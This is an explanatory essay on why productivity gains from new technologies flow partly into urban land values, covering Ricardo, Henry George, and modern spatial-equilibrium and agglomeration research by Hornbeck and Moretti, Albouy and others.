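# Why productivity gains from new technologies tend to end up in urban land values

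## Land, rent and the claim that progress enriches landowners

When a new technology makes a city's workers and firms more productive, part of the gain tends to end up in the price of the city's land. Higher wages and profits attract people and companies, and the newcomers bid for homes and offices near the work, where the supply of land is fixed. People have long disagreed about how much of the gain landowners take. David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), explained why land earns rent and concluded that better farming methods would at first lower it. Henry George, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), started from Ricardo's reasoning but argued that landowners end up with the whole benefit of progress.

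### Land and buildings, rent and price

A house sale includes both a building and the land under it. The building wears out and a builder could put up another, but nobody produced the land. John Stuart Mill, in *On Rent* (1848), described landowners as a class with a claim on a country's output because they owned something "which neither they nor any one else have produced".

Land value is the price of a plot without its building, and land rent is the yearly payment for using the plot alone. A tenant's monthly payment also covers the building and its repairs. Ricardo illustrated the difference with two neighbouring farms of equal size and fertility, one of which has barns, drains and hedges. A farmer will pay more for the improved farm, but the extra is a return on the money spent on the improvements. Ricardo used the word rent only for what the farmer pays to use the "original and indestructible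 powers of the soil". In a city, land rent depends mainly on what is within reach of the plot, such as jobs, customers, suppliers and a station, and has little to do with the soil.

George pointed out that land yields rent even without a tenant, because an owner who uses his own plot receives, as part of his income, what he could have got by letting it. He also described the selling price as rent in another form, because a buyer pays today for the right to all later rent. Land prices therefore depend on interest rates and expectations about future rent as well as on this year's rent.

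Land is harder to separate from buildings in practice, because buyers pay a single price for both, as the US housing finance regulator explained when it launched a new land price index (FHFA (2019)). Using builders' records, the US home builders' association put the median lot under a new detached house for sale at $60,000 in *Lot Values Trend Higher in 2024* (NAHB, 2025). That was a record before adjusting for inflation, but the median lot of 2005–2006 cost about $67,000 in 2024 dollars, and builders have since moved to smaller lots. Larson, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP codes, and Census Tracts*, instead used millions of appraisals from 2012 to 2019. They found that land prices rose faster than house prices in large metropolitan areas, so land made up a growing share of home values there. Lars Doucet, a writer on George's ideas, put that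 share at about 71% in San Francisco County in 2020, using the *AEI Land Price and Land Share Indicators*, a dataset that builds on the same research.

Land also differs from buildings in that a higher price does little to increase its supply. When bicycles become more expensive, manufacturers make more of them, which pulls the price back down. George, in the chapter *Effect of the Expectation Raised by Material Progress*, observed that this doesn't happen with land, because people can neither add to it nor take away from it. Engineers do sometimes create land by filling in a harbour, but they can't create a second plot beside the same railway station. People can, however, use a plot more intensively by building upwards, or bring other plots within reach by building roads and railways. Both weaken the landowner's position, to a degree that varies enormously from city to city.

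### Ricardo's law of rent

Ricardo imagined three plots that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain (a quarter is an old measure of about 290 litres) with the same labour and capital. While good land is plentiful, farmers work only the best plot and pay no rent, since anyone asked for rent could move to equally good land. When the population grows, farmers have to work the middle plot too. The best plot yields 10 quarters more than the middle one, and competition passes that difference to the landlord, because a farmer would do equally well paying 10 quarters for the best plot or farming the middle plot free. Once farmers have to work the worst plot as well, the best plot earns a rent of 20 quarters, the middle plot earns 10 and the worst earns nothing, so every farmer keeps 80.

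The rent of a plot is the difference between its yield and what the same effort would yield on the poorest land in use, which economists call the margin. The same reasoning applies to repeated investment in one plot. If a first £1,000 yields 100 quarters and a second £1,000 yields only 85, the landlord can claim the difference of 15 quarters. In a city, the second £1,000 roughly corresponds to adding a storey to a building.

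Now suppose that a new technology raises every yield by half. The effect on rents depends on whether anyone wants the extra grain.

| | Yield before | Rent before | Yield after | Rent after, all plots still in use | Rent after, demand for grain unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plot | 100 | 20 | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| Middle plot | 90 | 10 | 135 | 15 | 0 |
| Worst plot | 80 | 0 | 120 | 0 | out of use |
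| Total | 270 | 30 | 405 | 45 | 15 |

If people want all the extra grain, total rent rises by half, in step with output. If they want only the old 270 quarters, the best and middle plots can grow it all, so farmers abandon the worst plot and total rent halves. In Ricardo's own example, four successive investments yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters, and an improvement adds 25 to each. Total rent stays at 60 quarters while farmers make all four investments, then falls to 30 once they drop the least productive one. He expected rent to recover only after cheaper food had led to a larger population, which he thought would take a considerable time. He added that wealth often grows fastest when rent is flat or falling.

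Even where demand absorbs all the output, landlords in the table collect only 15 of the 135 extra quarters. For them to collect all 135, farming would have to spread to land so poor that it yields just 80 quarters with the new technology, or about 53 without it. Farmers everywhere would then keep 80, as before, and rents on the three original plots would be 70, 55 and 40. The law of rent alone therefore cannot predict who gains from an invention, because that depends on how far people have to move onto poorer land afterwards.

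### George's argument

George was a printer and journalist who had left school at 13, taught himself economics and spent two decades in California, often in debt. *Enemies or Allies?* (Whitaker, 1997) reports that several publishers turned down *Progress and Poverty* and that George had to prepare the printing plates at his own expense. By late 1881 he believed 75,000 to 100,000 copies were in circulation. The book set out to explain why poverty persisted in the richest places, and proposed a single tax on land rent as the cure.

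Part of the explanation is population. George asked his readers to picture an endless savannah where every acre is equally good. The first settler stops anywhere. The second stops beside the first, because neighbours can raise heavy timbers together and share a slaughtered bullock before it spoils. A blacksmith follows, then a store and a doctor, and in time a city. The first settler's land can grow no more wheat than before, but its owner is now a millionaire, and the land is worth more than the stone and plate-glass buildings on it. Ricardo had mostly explained rising rent by the need to farm poorer soil. George thought it was probably more important that a concentrated population makes particular land more productive.

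The other part concerns invention, on which George broke with Ricardo. In the chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, he held population fixed and supposed that an invention cut the labour and capital needed for any given output by a tenth. If the poorest land in use yields 20 to a standard amount of work, then after the invention, land that used to yield 18 yields 20 to the same amount of work. Better land now needs fewer workers, and those who lose their jobs there look for others. Because people always want more goods, somebody employs them on the land that used to yield 18. Competition then holds everyone's pay to what a worker can produce on that land, which is still 20, so the increase in output goes to the landowners.

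George argued that speculation makes matters worse for workers. Owners who expect rents to rise hold land back, which pushes building and farming further out than necessary. He saw evidence of this in the vacant lots of any growing city. In his example, the margin might then fall to 17, and workers would earn less than before the invention. He concluded that "all the advantages gained by the march of progress" go to landowners. He wrote that if a village is about to become a city with railways and electric light, a hard-headed businessman will expect neither interest nor common wages to rise, and will advise getting hold of a piece of ground.

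### What George assumed

The steps of this argument follow from one another, but several rest on premises that George stated without demonstrating. One premise is that all the land already has owners. George illustrated its importance with two examples from mining. In 1849, when anyone could dig for gold on Californian land, cooks in San Francisco restaurants earned $500 a month, though prices there had also soared, so their wages bought less than that figure implies. The Comstock silver mines, which came later, had owners, and their riches went largely into the selling price of the mines. A second premise is that workers cannot refuse a job, whatever its terms. A third is that people spend their gains on things that use a good deal of land. George's example was a rich man in his own city who had once fried his own bacon and now kept a town house filling a whole block, several country houses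 and a stud of racehorses. He granted that some people would take their gains as leisure or services instead, but set the point aside.

The most important premise concerns the supply of land of each quality. George admitted that if there is enough land of quality 19 to employ the displaced workers, the margin stops there, and workers and landowners share the gain about equally. The margin falls to exactly 18 only if the supply of each quality happens to be right. Landowners therefore capture the whole gain in only one of a range of possible cases, and where a real economy falls in that range has to be measured.

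George also made an arithmetic slip when he claimed that rent will take the entire increase in output if land value rises in proportion to output. Output equals rent plus wages plus interest by definition, as he wrote, so if rent grows in proportion to output, wages and interest together do too. In the table above, output and total rent both rise by half, and so does what the farmers keep. Rent takes the whole increase only if it grows by the same *amount* as output, which means growing many times faster if rent is a small share of output. George knew the difference, since in his discussion of population he allowed that wages might shrink as a proportion of output while growing as a quantity, but he often overlooked it in his conclusions.

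George's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He cited an estimate that English farm rents had risen 120-fold in money and 14-fold in wheat over five centuries, and asserted that greater productive power had nowhere raised the value of labour. Whitaker judges that George used facts "more illustratively than inductively". Contemporaries immediately disputed his claim about wages. In March 1883 the economist Alfred Marshall debated it in a Bristol newspaper with the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, in *Open Letters to Alfred Marshall*. Marshall conceded that a labourer's peck of wheat had bought more meat a century earlier, but maintained that it now bought many other important things that would once have cost very many pecks. Real wages in the industrial countries rose several times over in the following century, which supported Marshall's position.

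Even stagnant wages would not have proved that landowners took the gain. Productivity rose in early industrial Britain while wages stagnated, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) attributes this to the weak bargaining power of workers such as the hand-weavers displaced by power looms. If that explanation is right, the gain could just as well have gone to loom owners.

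### Technologies that reach every industry

George limited his claim to inventions in general use. He wrote that while a patent or a railway monopoly keeps an invention in few hands, its owners collect the benefit, and land values rise only as their charges fall. The inventions that best meet his condition are general-purpose technologies, which *General Purpose Technologies: Engines of Growth?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) describes as technologies that most of the economy uses, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and most AI researchers now put AI in the same class.

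An electric motor or a computer does little by itself for a textile mill or a bank. People in each trade have to design machines, software and working methods that use it. Their success gives suppliers a reason to improve the core technology, and the better version opens up further uses. This takes decades, and no single firm or industry owns all the results. Nearly every industry needs space, so a gain in any of them can raise bids for land. The slow spread makes the effect on land values hard to isolate, because a city's population, building rules and interest rates will also have changed over thirty years.

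### Three claims

People who say that progress enriches landowners may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The local effect is a rise in land values in the place where productivity rises. Ricardo's logic makes it likely, because the place has gained an advantage over the least productive land in use. Researchers can test for it by comparing places that a technology reached with similar places that it missed or reached later. They also have to check whether land values fell in the towns that people left, because some of the local gain may only have shifted from those towns.

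Full capture is the claim that landowners receive the entire gain, so that workers who rent are no better off. A jump in land prices is not enough to show this. In the table, rents rose by half, and farmers still kept 120 of the 135 extra quarters. Testing the claim requires measuring what renters can buy after paying for housing, and comparing the same kinds of worker before and after, since a booming city also changes who lives there.

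The rising land share claim is that land takes a growing share of national income or wealth as the economy grows. Testing it requires decades of national accounts that separate land from buildings. The claim can be true even if full capture is false. If total rent in the three-plot example had doubled from 30 to 60 quarters as output rose from 270 to 405, land's share would have risen from 11% to 15%, but the farmers' income would also have risen, from 240 quarters to 345. The claim can also be false even if land values soar in every boom town, if land elsewhere takes a smaller share of income or wealth, or if people spend only a little of their extra income on space.

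## How a city's productivity gain is divided between workers and landowners

George argued that pay everywhere depends on what workers can earn on the poorest land in use. Modern urban economists make a similar argument, but the workers' alternative is another city. Employers in a booming city have to offer outsiders something better than they have at home, and how much better depends on how readily people move and how much room the city has for them.

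Cities are in spatial equilibrium when nobody would gain by moving, given the wages, housing costs and local attractions (amenities) of each place. Economists usually trace the standard model to Sherwin Rosen (1979) and Jennifer Roback (1982). In that model, a city has high rents and high wages if its firms are unusually productive, and high rents but ordinary wages if people like living there.

### A model with two cities

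Hornbeck and Moretti (2019), in *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth*, use a version with two cities, a and b, which start out identical. Firms in both sell the same product at a fixed world price and pay each worker what the last worker hired adds to output. The two cities share a fixed number of workers, who all rent their homes, and each city's demand for housing is proportional to its population. Then total factor productivity (TFP), the output that firms get from given amounts of labour, capital and materials, rises by D per cent in city b only.

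Firms in b now want more workers and offer higher wages, so some people leave a. As b fills up, each extra worker adds a little less to output, which trims the wage rise, and the newcomers push up rents. The opposite happens in a, where workers become scarcer and homes easier to find. People stop moving when the next person in line would gain nothing by it. Where that point lies depends on a few numbers:

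- β is the share of their budget that people spend on housing.
- h is the percentage by which a city's wage falls when its workforce grows by 1%.
- s measures how attached people are to their own city. When s is large, many people will move only for a large gain.
- ka and kb are the percentages by which rents in a and b rise when the population there grows by 1%. They are small where building is easy.

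The real wage is the wage adjusted for rent, so it changes by the change in the wage minus β times the change in rent. M stands for β(ka + kb) + 2h + s. In the last two columns, β, h and s are each 0.3 and ka is 1.

| Change | Formula | kb = 1 | kb = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in b | D / M | +0.67D | +0.42D |
| Wage in b | D(β(ka + kb) + h + s) / M | +0.8D | +0.875D |
| Rent in b | D·kb / M | +0.67D | +1.67D |
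| Real wage in b | D(βka + h + s) / M | +0.6D | +0.375D |
| Rent in a | −D·ka / M | −0.67D | −0.42D |
| Real wage in a | D(βka + h) / M | +0.4D | +0.25D |

Suppose D is 10% and housing is equally easy to add in both cities (kb = 1). Wages in b would rise by 10% if nobody moved, but b's workforce grows by 6.7%, so they rise by only 8%. Rents in b go up by 6.7%, which costs a household that spends 30% of its budget on housing about 2%, so renters there are 6% better off. In city a, wages rise by 2% and rents fall by 6.7%, so renters gain 4% although their employers are no more productive. The 2% gap between the two cities compensates the last person to move for leaving a place they preferred.

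If housing in b is much harder to add (kb = 4), rents there rise by 16.7%. Wages rise slightly more than before, because fewer newcomers compete for jobs, but renters keep only 3.75%. Renters in a also do worse, gaining 2.5% instead of 4%, because fewer people leave for b.

Across both cities, productivity rises 5% on average, because half of the economy has become 10% more productive. When kb = 1, landlords in a lose exactly what landlords in b gain, and renters gain 5% on average, the whole rise in productivity. When kb = 4, renters gain about 3.1% on average, and landlords as a group receive the remaining 1.9%, a little over a third of the total. In this model, landowners as a group profit only if the boom happens where housing is harder to add than in the places people leave. This result depends heavily on the assumption that housing demand follows the number of people. If better-paid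 people also want larger homes, rents can rise in both cities at once.

### Full capture and its opposite

In the two extreme cases of the formulas, landowners get either all of the gain or none of it. If nobody can build any more housing in b, kb is infinite, and outsiders bid for the existing homes until living in b is no better than before. Wages there rise by the full 10% and rents by 33%, which absorbs the entire raise at a housing share of 30% (full capture). If people are so attached to their cities that nobody will move at any wage, s is infinite. No outsiders bid for homes in b, so rents stay where they were and local workers keep the full 10%.

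Nobody moves in either case, so the amount of migration is a poor guide to who gained. That depends on whether outsiders would like to come. Economists call the final division of a gain its incidence, and the usual rule is that most of the gain goes to whoever can adjust least. In one case that is the owners of the homes, and in the other it is the local workers.

Landowners can also capture the whole gain when the amount of housing isn't fixed. Suppose that b is one small city among hundreds and that people have no attachment to any of them. Its boom is too small to change living standards elsewhere, and newcomers keep arriving as long as b offers more. Either rents rise or the extra workers bring wages back down, and renters in b gain nothing. Albouy (2009), in *What Are Cities Worth?*, cites Ricardo and George among the sources of the standard prediction that land rents fully reflect local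 advantages when everything except land can move. How well this prediction describes real cities depends on how mobile people are.

### Evidence from 193 American metropolitan areas

Hornbeck and Moretti measured this division by comparing growth in manufacturing total factor productivity (TFP) in 193 metropolitan areas between about 1980 and 1990 with changes in full-time workers' earnings, employment and housing costs up to 1990, 2000 and 2010. They calculated TFP from confidential Census Bureau records on individual plants. Manufacturing provided about a third of private-sector jobs at the time. Average TFP rose by 5.3% over the decade, but it fell by 2.2% or more in a tenth of the cities and rose by 13.7% or more in another tenth. Their measure uses the value of output, so it also counts a rise in the price of a city's products as productivity growth. That is reasonable for a study of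 labour demand, but it means the results don't reflect technology alone.

A simple comparison of cities would mislead. A city that improves its schools may become more productive and more attractive at the same time, and errors in measured TFP hide part of its true effect. Hornbeck and Moretti therefore used only the part of each city's TFP growth that they could predict from events outside it. They had four such predictors, which economists call instrumental variables:

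- TFP growth in the rest of the country in the industries that the city already had in 1980
- patenting elsewhere in the fields in which the city's inventors were already active
- growth in other rich countries' exports from the city's industries
- stock market returns in the city's industries, which investors could hardly have foreseen in 1980

The largest predicted gains are in Richmond for the industry measure, Stamford for patents, Lexington for exports and Greenville for stock returns, but all four predictors lead to broadly similar conclusions. A 1% rise in TFP raised earnings by 1.45% to 2.27% by 2000, and rents by 1.47% to 2.25%. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because patents and exports predict TFP only weakly and the estimates based on them are imprecise. All the estimates also depend on the assumption that cities with fast-improving industries would otherwise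 have developed like the rest.

The main estimates below use the industry predictor. Each figure is the percentage change between 1980 and 2000 that resulted from a 1% rise in TFP.

| | All workers | College degree | Some college | High school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 4.16 | 5.82 | 4.88 | 3.23 |
| Earnings | 1.45 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Rents | 1.47 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| Home values | 2.46 | 1.83 | 2.14 | 2.54 |
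| Purchasing power, renters | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Purchasing power, owners who stay | 1.11 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Purchasing power, owners who cash in | 1.60 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 1.38 |

Earnings rose by more than productivity, which cannot happen in the two-city model. Hornbeck and Moretti suggest that the city's growth made its firms and workers even more productive. Home values rose more than rents, probably because buyers expected rents to keep rising.

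The change in workers' purchasing power is estimated as the rise in earnings minus 0.56 times the rise in rents. Housing's share of spending accounts for about 0.33 of that figure, and the other 0.23 allows for haircuts, restaurant meals and other local services, which become more expensive as rents rise. Owners who bought before the boom escape the higher rents. Those who stay pay only the higher prices of local services, while those who sell and move somewhere cheaper, or whose heirs do, can also spend the increase in the value of their home. Owners gain roughly 1.8 to 2.6 times as much as renters. Local workers therefore received much of their gain as owners of housing.

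Hornbeck and Moretti write that renters lose roughly two-thirds of their raise to higher local costs, and NBER's *Who Gains When a City Has a Productivity Spurt?* (2018) repeats the figure. The estimates for all workers imply a somewhat smaller loss of 57%. But earnings rose by less within each of the three education groups than for workers as a whole, because graduates moved in fastest and pulled up the average. Within education groups, renters kept between a fifth and just over a third of their raise. For renters with a degree or some college, the gain in purchasing power is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Higher local costs therefore came close to absorbing the whole raise for educated renters in a booming city, though the estimates are too imprecise to show whether they did.

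The differences between groups fit the model reasonably well. Graduates move more readily, which corresponds to a low s, and they gained less in the booming city than people who had not gone to college. Rents also rose more where housing was hard to add, by 2.3% against 1.2% elsewhere, but that difference is not statistically significant.

Landowners receive only part of the increase in rents and other local costs. By 2000, TFP growth in the average renter's own city had raised their annual earnings by $3,823 in 2017 dollars. Higher housing costs absorbed $1,286 of this, and higher prices for other local goods and services absorbed $900. About a third of the raise therefore went to the owners of housing, and some of the rest paid for higher wages for local workers such as hairdressers and cooks.

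### Gains and losses in other cities

When workers move to a booming city, employers in the cities they leave have fewer applicants and landlords have fewer tenants. To estimate how many workers each city drew in, Hornbeck and Moretti multiplied its TFP growth by the estimated effect of TFP growth on employment. They divided those workers among cities of origin in the same proportions as people who had moved between 1975 and 1980. They then calculated how much the departures raised wages and lowered rents in the cities of origin, using published estimates of how rents respond to population and an assumption about how wages respond to the size of the workforce.

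In Houston, for example, TFP growth of 2.4% drew in about 86,000 workers, including about 4,600 from Dallas and 3,200 from Austin. It raised earnings in Houston by $1,490 per worker. In the average other city it raised earnings by only $9 and lowered rents by $8, but there are 192 other cities. The following totals for the average renter add up the effects of every city's TFP growth, again as changes in annual amounts by 2000, in 2017 dollars.

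| | From own city's growth | From growth elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +3,823 | +931 | +4,754 |
| Housing costs | +1,286 | −1,059 | +227 |
| Other local costs | +900 | −741 | +159 |
| Purchasing power | +1,636 | +2,731 | +4,367 |

Renters gained more from productivity growth in other cities than from growth in their own. Homeowners got about a quarter of their gain from other cities, because falling rents don't help them. For renters and owners combined, Hornbeck and Moretti estimate that 38% of the gain came from other cities. With all effects included, the two groups gained about equally, by 11% to 12% of their 1980 earnings over twenty years.

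These totals are strong evidence that landowners do not capture the full gain at the national level. Higher housing costs offset a third of renters' extra earnings in the cities that boomed, but only about 5% once the lower rents elsewhere are included. Landowners' gains in San Jose were mostly offset by landowners' losses in other cities. Hornbeck said in Chicago Booth's *Who Benefits Most from Productivity Growth?* that "homeowners across the US are not capturing a substantial portion of the gains".

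Cities with little TFP growth of their own were no more likely than others to benefit from growth elsewhere, so those benefits didn't make gains more equal across cities. By 2000, annual purchasing power had risen by nearly $14,000 for renters in Charleston, South Carolina, and by about $400 for renters in St. Louis, compared with an average of $4,367.

The 5% figure calls for caution because Hornbeck and Moretti describe their estimates for other cities as an order of magnitude, and those estimates ignore immigration from abroad. More importantly, the estimates come from comparing cities with one another, so they would miss any rise in rents that happened everywhere. If a richer population spends more on space in every city, land could take a growing share of national income even though migration between cities only moves rents from one city to another. The results are therefore much stronger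 evidence on whether landowners capture a city's whole productivity gain than on whether land's share of national income is rising.

All these figures come from the 2019 working paper and may have changed in revision. Hornbeck and Moretti (2024) kept the main conclusions in the journal version of *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth*: local workers gain after paying for housing, less educated workers gain more locally, and the effects on other cities are large and favour graduates.

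### Does the higher pay survive the rent?

Card, Rothstein and Yi (2023), in *Location, Location, Location*, concluded that the higher pay in an expensive city today doesn't cover the higher rent for someone who moves there. They used earnings records for 112 million American workers from 2010 to 2018, and followed people who changed employers to separate the effect of a place on pay from the effect of its workers' ability. They compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which people travel to work. About half of the differences in average pay between these zones reflect differences between the workers, and a person who moved would not gain that half.

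The same person earns about 2.4% more in an area twice as large, but housing there costs about 15% more. If housing takes a third of a worker's budget, the extra cost is about 5% of that budget, or twice the raise. A broader measure of living costs rises by only 2.8% when an area's size doubles. By that measure, graduates roughly break even because their pay rises by 3%, while workers without a degree still lose because theirs rises by only 1.4%. *Location, Location, Location* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, journal version, 2025) likewise found that people who move to higher-wage areas can afford no more than before.

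Veuger (2024), in *Housing and the American worker*, is more optimistic about graduates. He found that they still earn more in dense areas after paying for housing, but that the advantage for people with a high school education or less had vanished by 2000 and become a clear disadvantage by 2019. Differences in ability may explain the disagreement about graduates. Card and colleagues found that the most able graduates concentrate in large, high-wage places, which accounts for about two-thirds of the extra return to a degree there. A comparison that doesn't adjust for this will overstate how much graduates gain from living in big cities.

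Rents also include what people pay for amenities, so these findings don't establish that landowners take all of a productive city's advantage, or more than all of it. If a city has a mild climate and good restaurants as well as productive firms, people will accept a lower real wage to live there, and housing costs can exceed the pay advantage even if landowners haven't taken the whole productivity gain. Card and colleagues offer this explanation but don't test it. They also compared places as they are, whereas Hornbeck and Moretti measured what happened after productivity changed. In spatial equilibrium, we would expect a newcomer only to break even, but residents who would have stayed anyway may still gain.

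A boom today may not leave renters the share of the gain that Hornbeck and Moretti found. The renters they studied worked in a manufacturing economy between 1980 and 2000, and Veuger's figures suggest that less educated workers now do considerably worse in dense cities.

### The part that reaches land

Landowners do not necessarily receive all of a city's productivity gain, even if workers receive none of it. Albouy showed this by adding federal taxes to the Rosen-Roback model. He assumes that each city is small and that households are identical and fully mobile, so workers are equally well off everywhere. Without federal taxes, landowners collect the full value of any local advantage.

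Suppose wages are taxed and firms in one city have a productivity advantage worth $100 a year. Workers will come only if their pay covers the higher local prices. Local builders and hairdressers need higher pay for the same reason, which raises prices and pay further, and wages end up rising by $128. The federal government taxes wages without regard to local living costs and takes $37. The remaining $91 or so goes to higher prices for housing and services. Landowners receive $63, because part of the $91 pays the higher wages of the people who provide those services.

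Albouy calculated the 63% from typical tax rates and spending patterns, not from observed land prices. His assumptions also leave workers with none of the gain, which is an extreme case. If people are attached to where they live, as Hornbeck and Moretti's results suggest, landowners should get less. For amenities that make a city pleasant, taxes have the opposite effect. People accept lower wages to live there and so pay less tax, and land rents rise by $119 for every $100 the amenities are worth.

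Albouy also derived a formula for estimating land rents from housing costs. Land accounts for roughly 23% of the cost of housing in his figures, so if land alone makes housing 1% more expensive, land rents must be about 4% higher. Housing also costs more where builders earn more, so the formula multiplies the percentage gap in housing costs by 4.29 and then subtracts 2.75 times the gap in wages. In a city where housing costs 10% more than average and wages are 5% higher, land rents are about 29% higher. Applied to Hornbeck and Moretti's estimates, the formula implies that a 1% rise in TFP raises land rents by about 2.3%, compared with more than 6% without the wage adjustment.

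*What Are Cities Worth?* (Albouy 2016) reported large differences in land rents between metropolitan areas. Using data from 2000, Albouy ranked San Francisco first for both productivity and the total value of its advantages, and concluded that productivity explains more of the variation in wages and housing costs than quality of life does. This fits poorly with the idea that amenities explain why big-city pay doesn't cover the rent. However, he adjusted wages only for traits that appear in census records. If Card and colleagues are right that these traits understate differences in ability, he probably mistook some workers' ability for the productivity of their cities, and rated those cities as less pleasant than they are.

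His formula also assumes that builders are equally efficient everywhere. Where planning rules or steep terrain make homes expensive to build, it counts the extra cost as land rent, so it probably overstates land rents in cities like San Francisco.

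## Why productive firms cluster and why they pay for it in land

A city's growth can make its firms and workers more productive, which may be why earnings in the booming cities Hornbeck and Moretti studied rose by more than the initial productivity gain. Economists call such benefits agglomeration economies. Without them, it would be hard to explain why so many firms pay high rents and wages when cheap land is available elsewhere.

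### What firms gain from having neighbours

A specialised supplier, such as a company that tests microchips, has to buy its equipment before it serves any customers. It can survive only near many customers, who together cover the cost of equipment that none could afford alone. A large city also makes it easier to fill unusual jobs. An engineer with a rare skill can change employers without moving house, and an employer can choose among several such engineers. People also learn from one another by changing jobs, meeting and watching what rivals do. Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that in such places the secrets of a trade are "in the air".

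A firm that moves in adds to these benefits for its neighbours, who don't pay it for doing so. But anyone who wants the benefits has to occupy space nearby, and the owner of that space can charge for it.

### How much productivity rises with city size

Economists express the productivity gain from city size as an elasticity, the percentage by which productivity rises when a city's population is 1% larger. With an elasticity of 0.05, doubling a city's population makes the same worker about 3.5% more productive.

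Simple comparisons between cities overstate how much city size raises productivity, because more productive people tend to live in larger cities. Among OECD metropolitan areas of more than 500,000 people, labour productivity is 0.12% higher where the population is 1% larger, according to *The role of urban agglomerations for economic and productivity growth*. For comparable workers the figure is only 0.02% to 0.05%. Even so, a worker in Madrid (6 million inhabitants) is nearly 15% more productive than a similar worker in Toledo (120,000). Puga (2024), who shows an elasticity of 0.051 for earnings in Peruvian cities, notes that pay may also be higher in big cities because some places have natural advantages and because firms may have to compensate workers for high living costs and crowding.

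Most estimates use only wages, so they miss part of the gain. If a firm in a big city pays more for staff and offices than a small-town firm selling the same product at the same price, the big-city firm can survive only if its TFP is higher. The TFP difference has to match the extra costs, each weighted by its share of the firm's spending.

Ahlfeldt, Heblich and colleagues (2026), in *The price of productivity*, applied this reasoning to Germany. They used five million advertisements for commercial property, mostly offices, to estimate rents in the business centres of 258 local labour markets. Because productive cities also attract people, they used only the part of today's population that they could predict from the population in 1871. They found that central commercial rents are about 0.145% higher where the population is 1% larger. Assuming that firms spend 15% of their budget on floor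 space and 85% on labour, and that wages rise by 0.02% to 0.04%, the elasticity of TFP is:

0.15 × 0.145 + 0.85 × (0.02 to 0.04) = about 0.04 to 0.06

The average combines very different effects across labour markets. In a German labour market of typical size, central rents hardly respond to population, but in one the size of Augsburg's, with 690,000 people, the estimate implies an elasticity of TFP of 0.07 to 0.09.

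These figures may be somewhat too high. Restaurants and shops can pay high rents in a big city by charging local customers more, even if they are no more productive. The rents are also for the city centre, where only some firms are located. And if a river that made a town large in 1871 still helps its firms today, the method counts that help as a benefit of size. An elasticity of about 0.05 still seems a reasonable middle figure.

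### Rent in a city with one centre

Bid rent is the most someone would pay for a location. Arnott and Stiglitz (1979), in *Aggregate Land Rents, Expenditure on Public Goods, and Optimal City Size*, start with a city where all the jobs are at one point, identical households live around it on plots of equal size, and land beyond the edge is free.

If such a city has a million workers and a radius of 15 km, each worker has a plot of about 700 square metres. Commuting costs $1,000 a year for each kilometre between home and the centre. A worker at the edge spends $15,000 a year on commuting and pays no land rent. A worker 5 km from the centre spends $5,000, so other workers will bid for that plot until its rent reaches $10,000. At any distance, land rent equals the commuting cost saved by not living at the edge, so every worker spends $15,000 a year on rent and commuting combined.

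This calculation doesn't include workers' productivity. If they produce 10% more and nothing else changes, land rents stay the same and workers keep the whole gain. Rents rise if the gain attracts newcomers, who have to live further out. Each kilometre the city's edge moves out adds $1,000 a year to the rent on every existing plot. Rents also rise if higher pay makes people value their travel time more, because this raises the cost of commuting. A 10% increase in that cost raises land rent by $1,500 at the centre, by $750 halfway out and not at all at the edge.

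Firms also raise the value of central land. People can commute to any employer in the city, so a firm in the centre pays roughly the same wages as a firm elsewhere, and whatever it gains from its location goes into rent. Floor space is only about 15% of a firm's costs, so a site that makes the firm 1% more productive can rent for almost 7% more. In the largest German labour markets, Ahlfeldt and colleagues found that commercial rents fall by 17% with each kilometre from the centre, compared with 13% for residential rents. If floor space is 15% of costs, the fall in commercial rents implies that firms' productivity drops by about 2.5% per kilometre. Developers also build taller where floor space is expensive, so the owner of a central plot collects the higher rent on more floors.

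In Germany, central locations seem to have gained more than outlying ones only in large cities. Between 2008 and 2022, commercial rents in labour markets of more than 750,000 people rose by 63% within 5 km of the centre and by 50% beyond 20 km. In smaller labour markets, they rose by about 52% at every distance. Rents for homes followed the same pattern.

Describing a city as having one centre is crude but works fairly well in Germany, where about three-quarters of labour markets have no more than one dense business district. In the large labour markets, distance from the centre explains about two-thirds of the variation in rents. Planning rules probably explain some of the rest. In Berlin, commercial rents exceed residential rents at every distance from the centre, even though households should outbid firms further out. Ahlfeldt and colleagues think this is because zoning there favours housing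 and so keeps commercial space scarce.

### How much of a city's output goes to land

In a round city like the one above, total land rent is exactly half of total commuting cost. Arnott and Stiglitz credit a geometric proof to the economist Herbert Mohring. In the proof, each household's combined spending on rent and commuting is a height above its home on a flat map of the city. Everyone spends $15,000, so these heights form a cylinder. The rent part is highest in the middle and falls steadily to zero at the edge, so it forms a cone inside the cylinder. A cone has a third of the volume of a cylinder with the same base and height, so rent is a third of total spending and commuting is two-thirds. The average worker in the example pays $5,000 in land rent and $10,000 for commuting.

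The next step is to find the population at which people are best off. A larger city makes workers more productive but lengthens their commute. Let N be the number of workers and ε the agglomeration elasticity. Commuting cost per worker rises with the square root of N, because a city with four times as many plots is twice as wide. If residents share the land rents among themselves, income per worker after commuting is:

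A × N^ε − k × √N

A stands for the city's underlying productivity, and k depends on the cost of travel. When the population grows by 1%, output per worker rises by ε per cent and commuting cost per worker rises by half a per cent. Growth makes people better off until the two changes are equal in dollars. At that point:

ε × output = ½ × commuting cost = land rent

If ε is 0.05, land rent is 5% of output. The example city is at its best size if each worker produces $100,000, because 5% of that is the $5,000 the average worker pays in land rent. For the elasticities estimated above, 0.02 to 0.09, land rent would be 2% to 9% of output.

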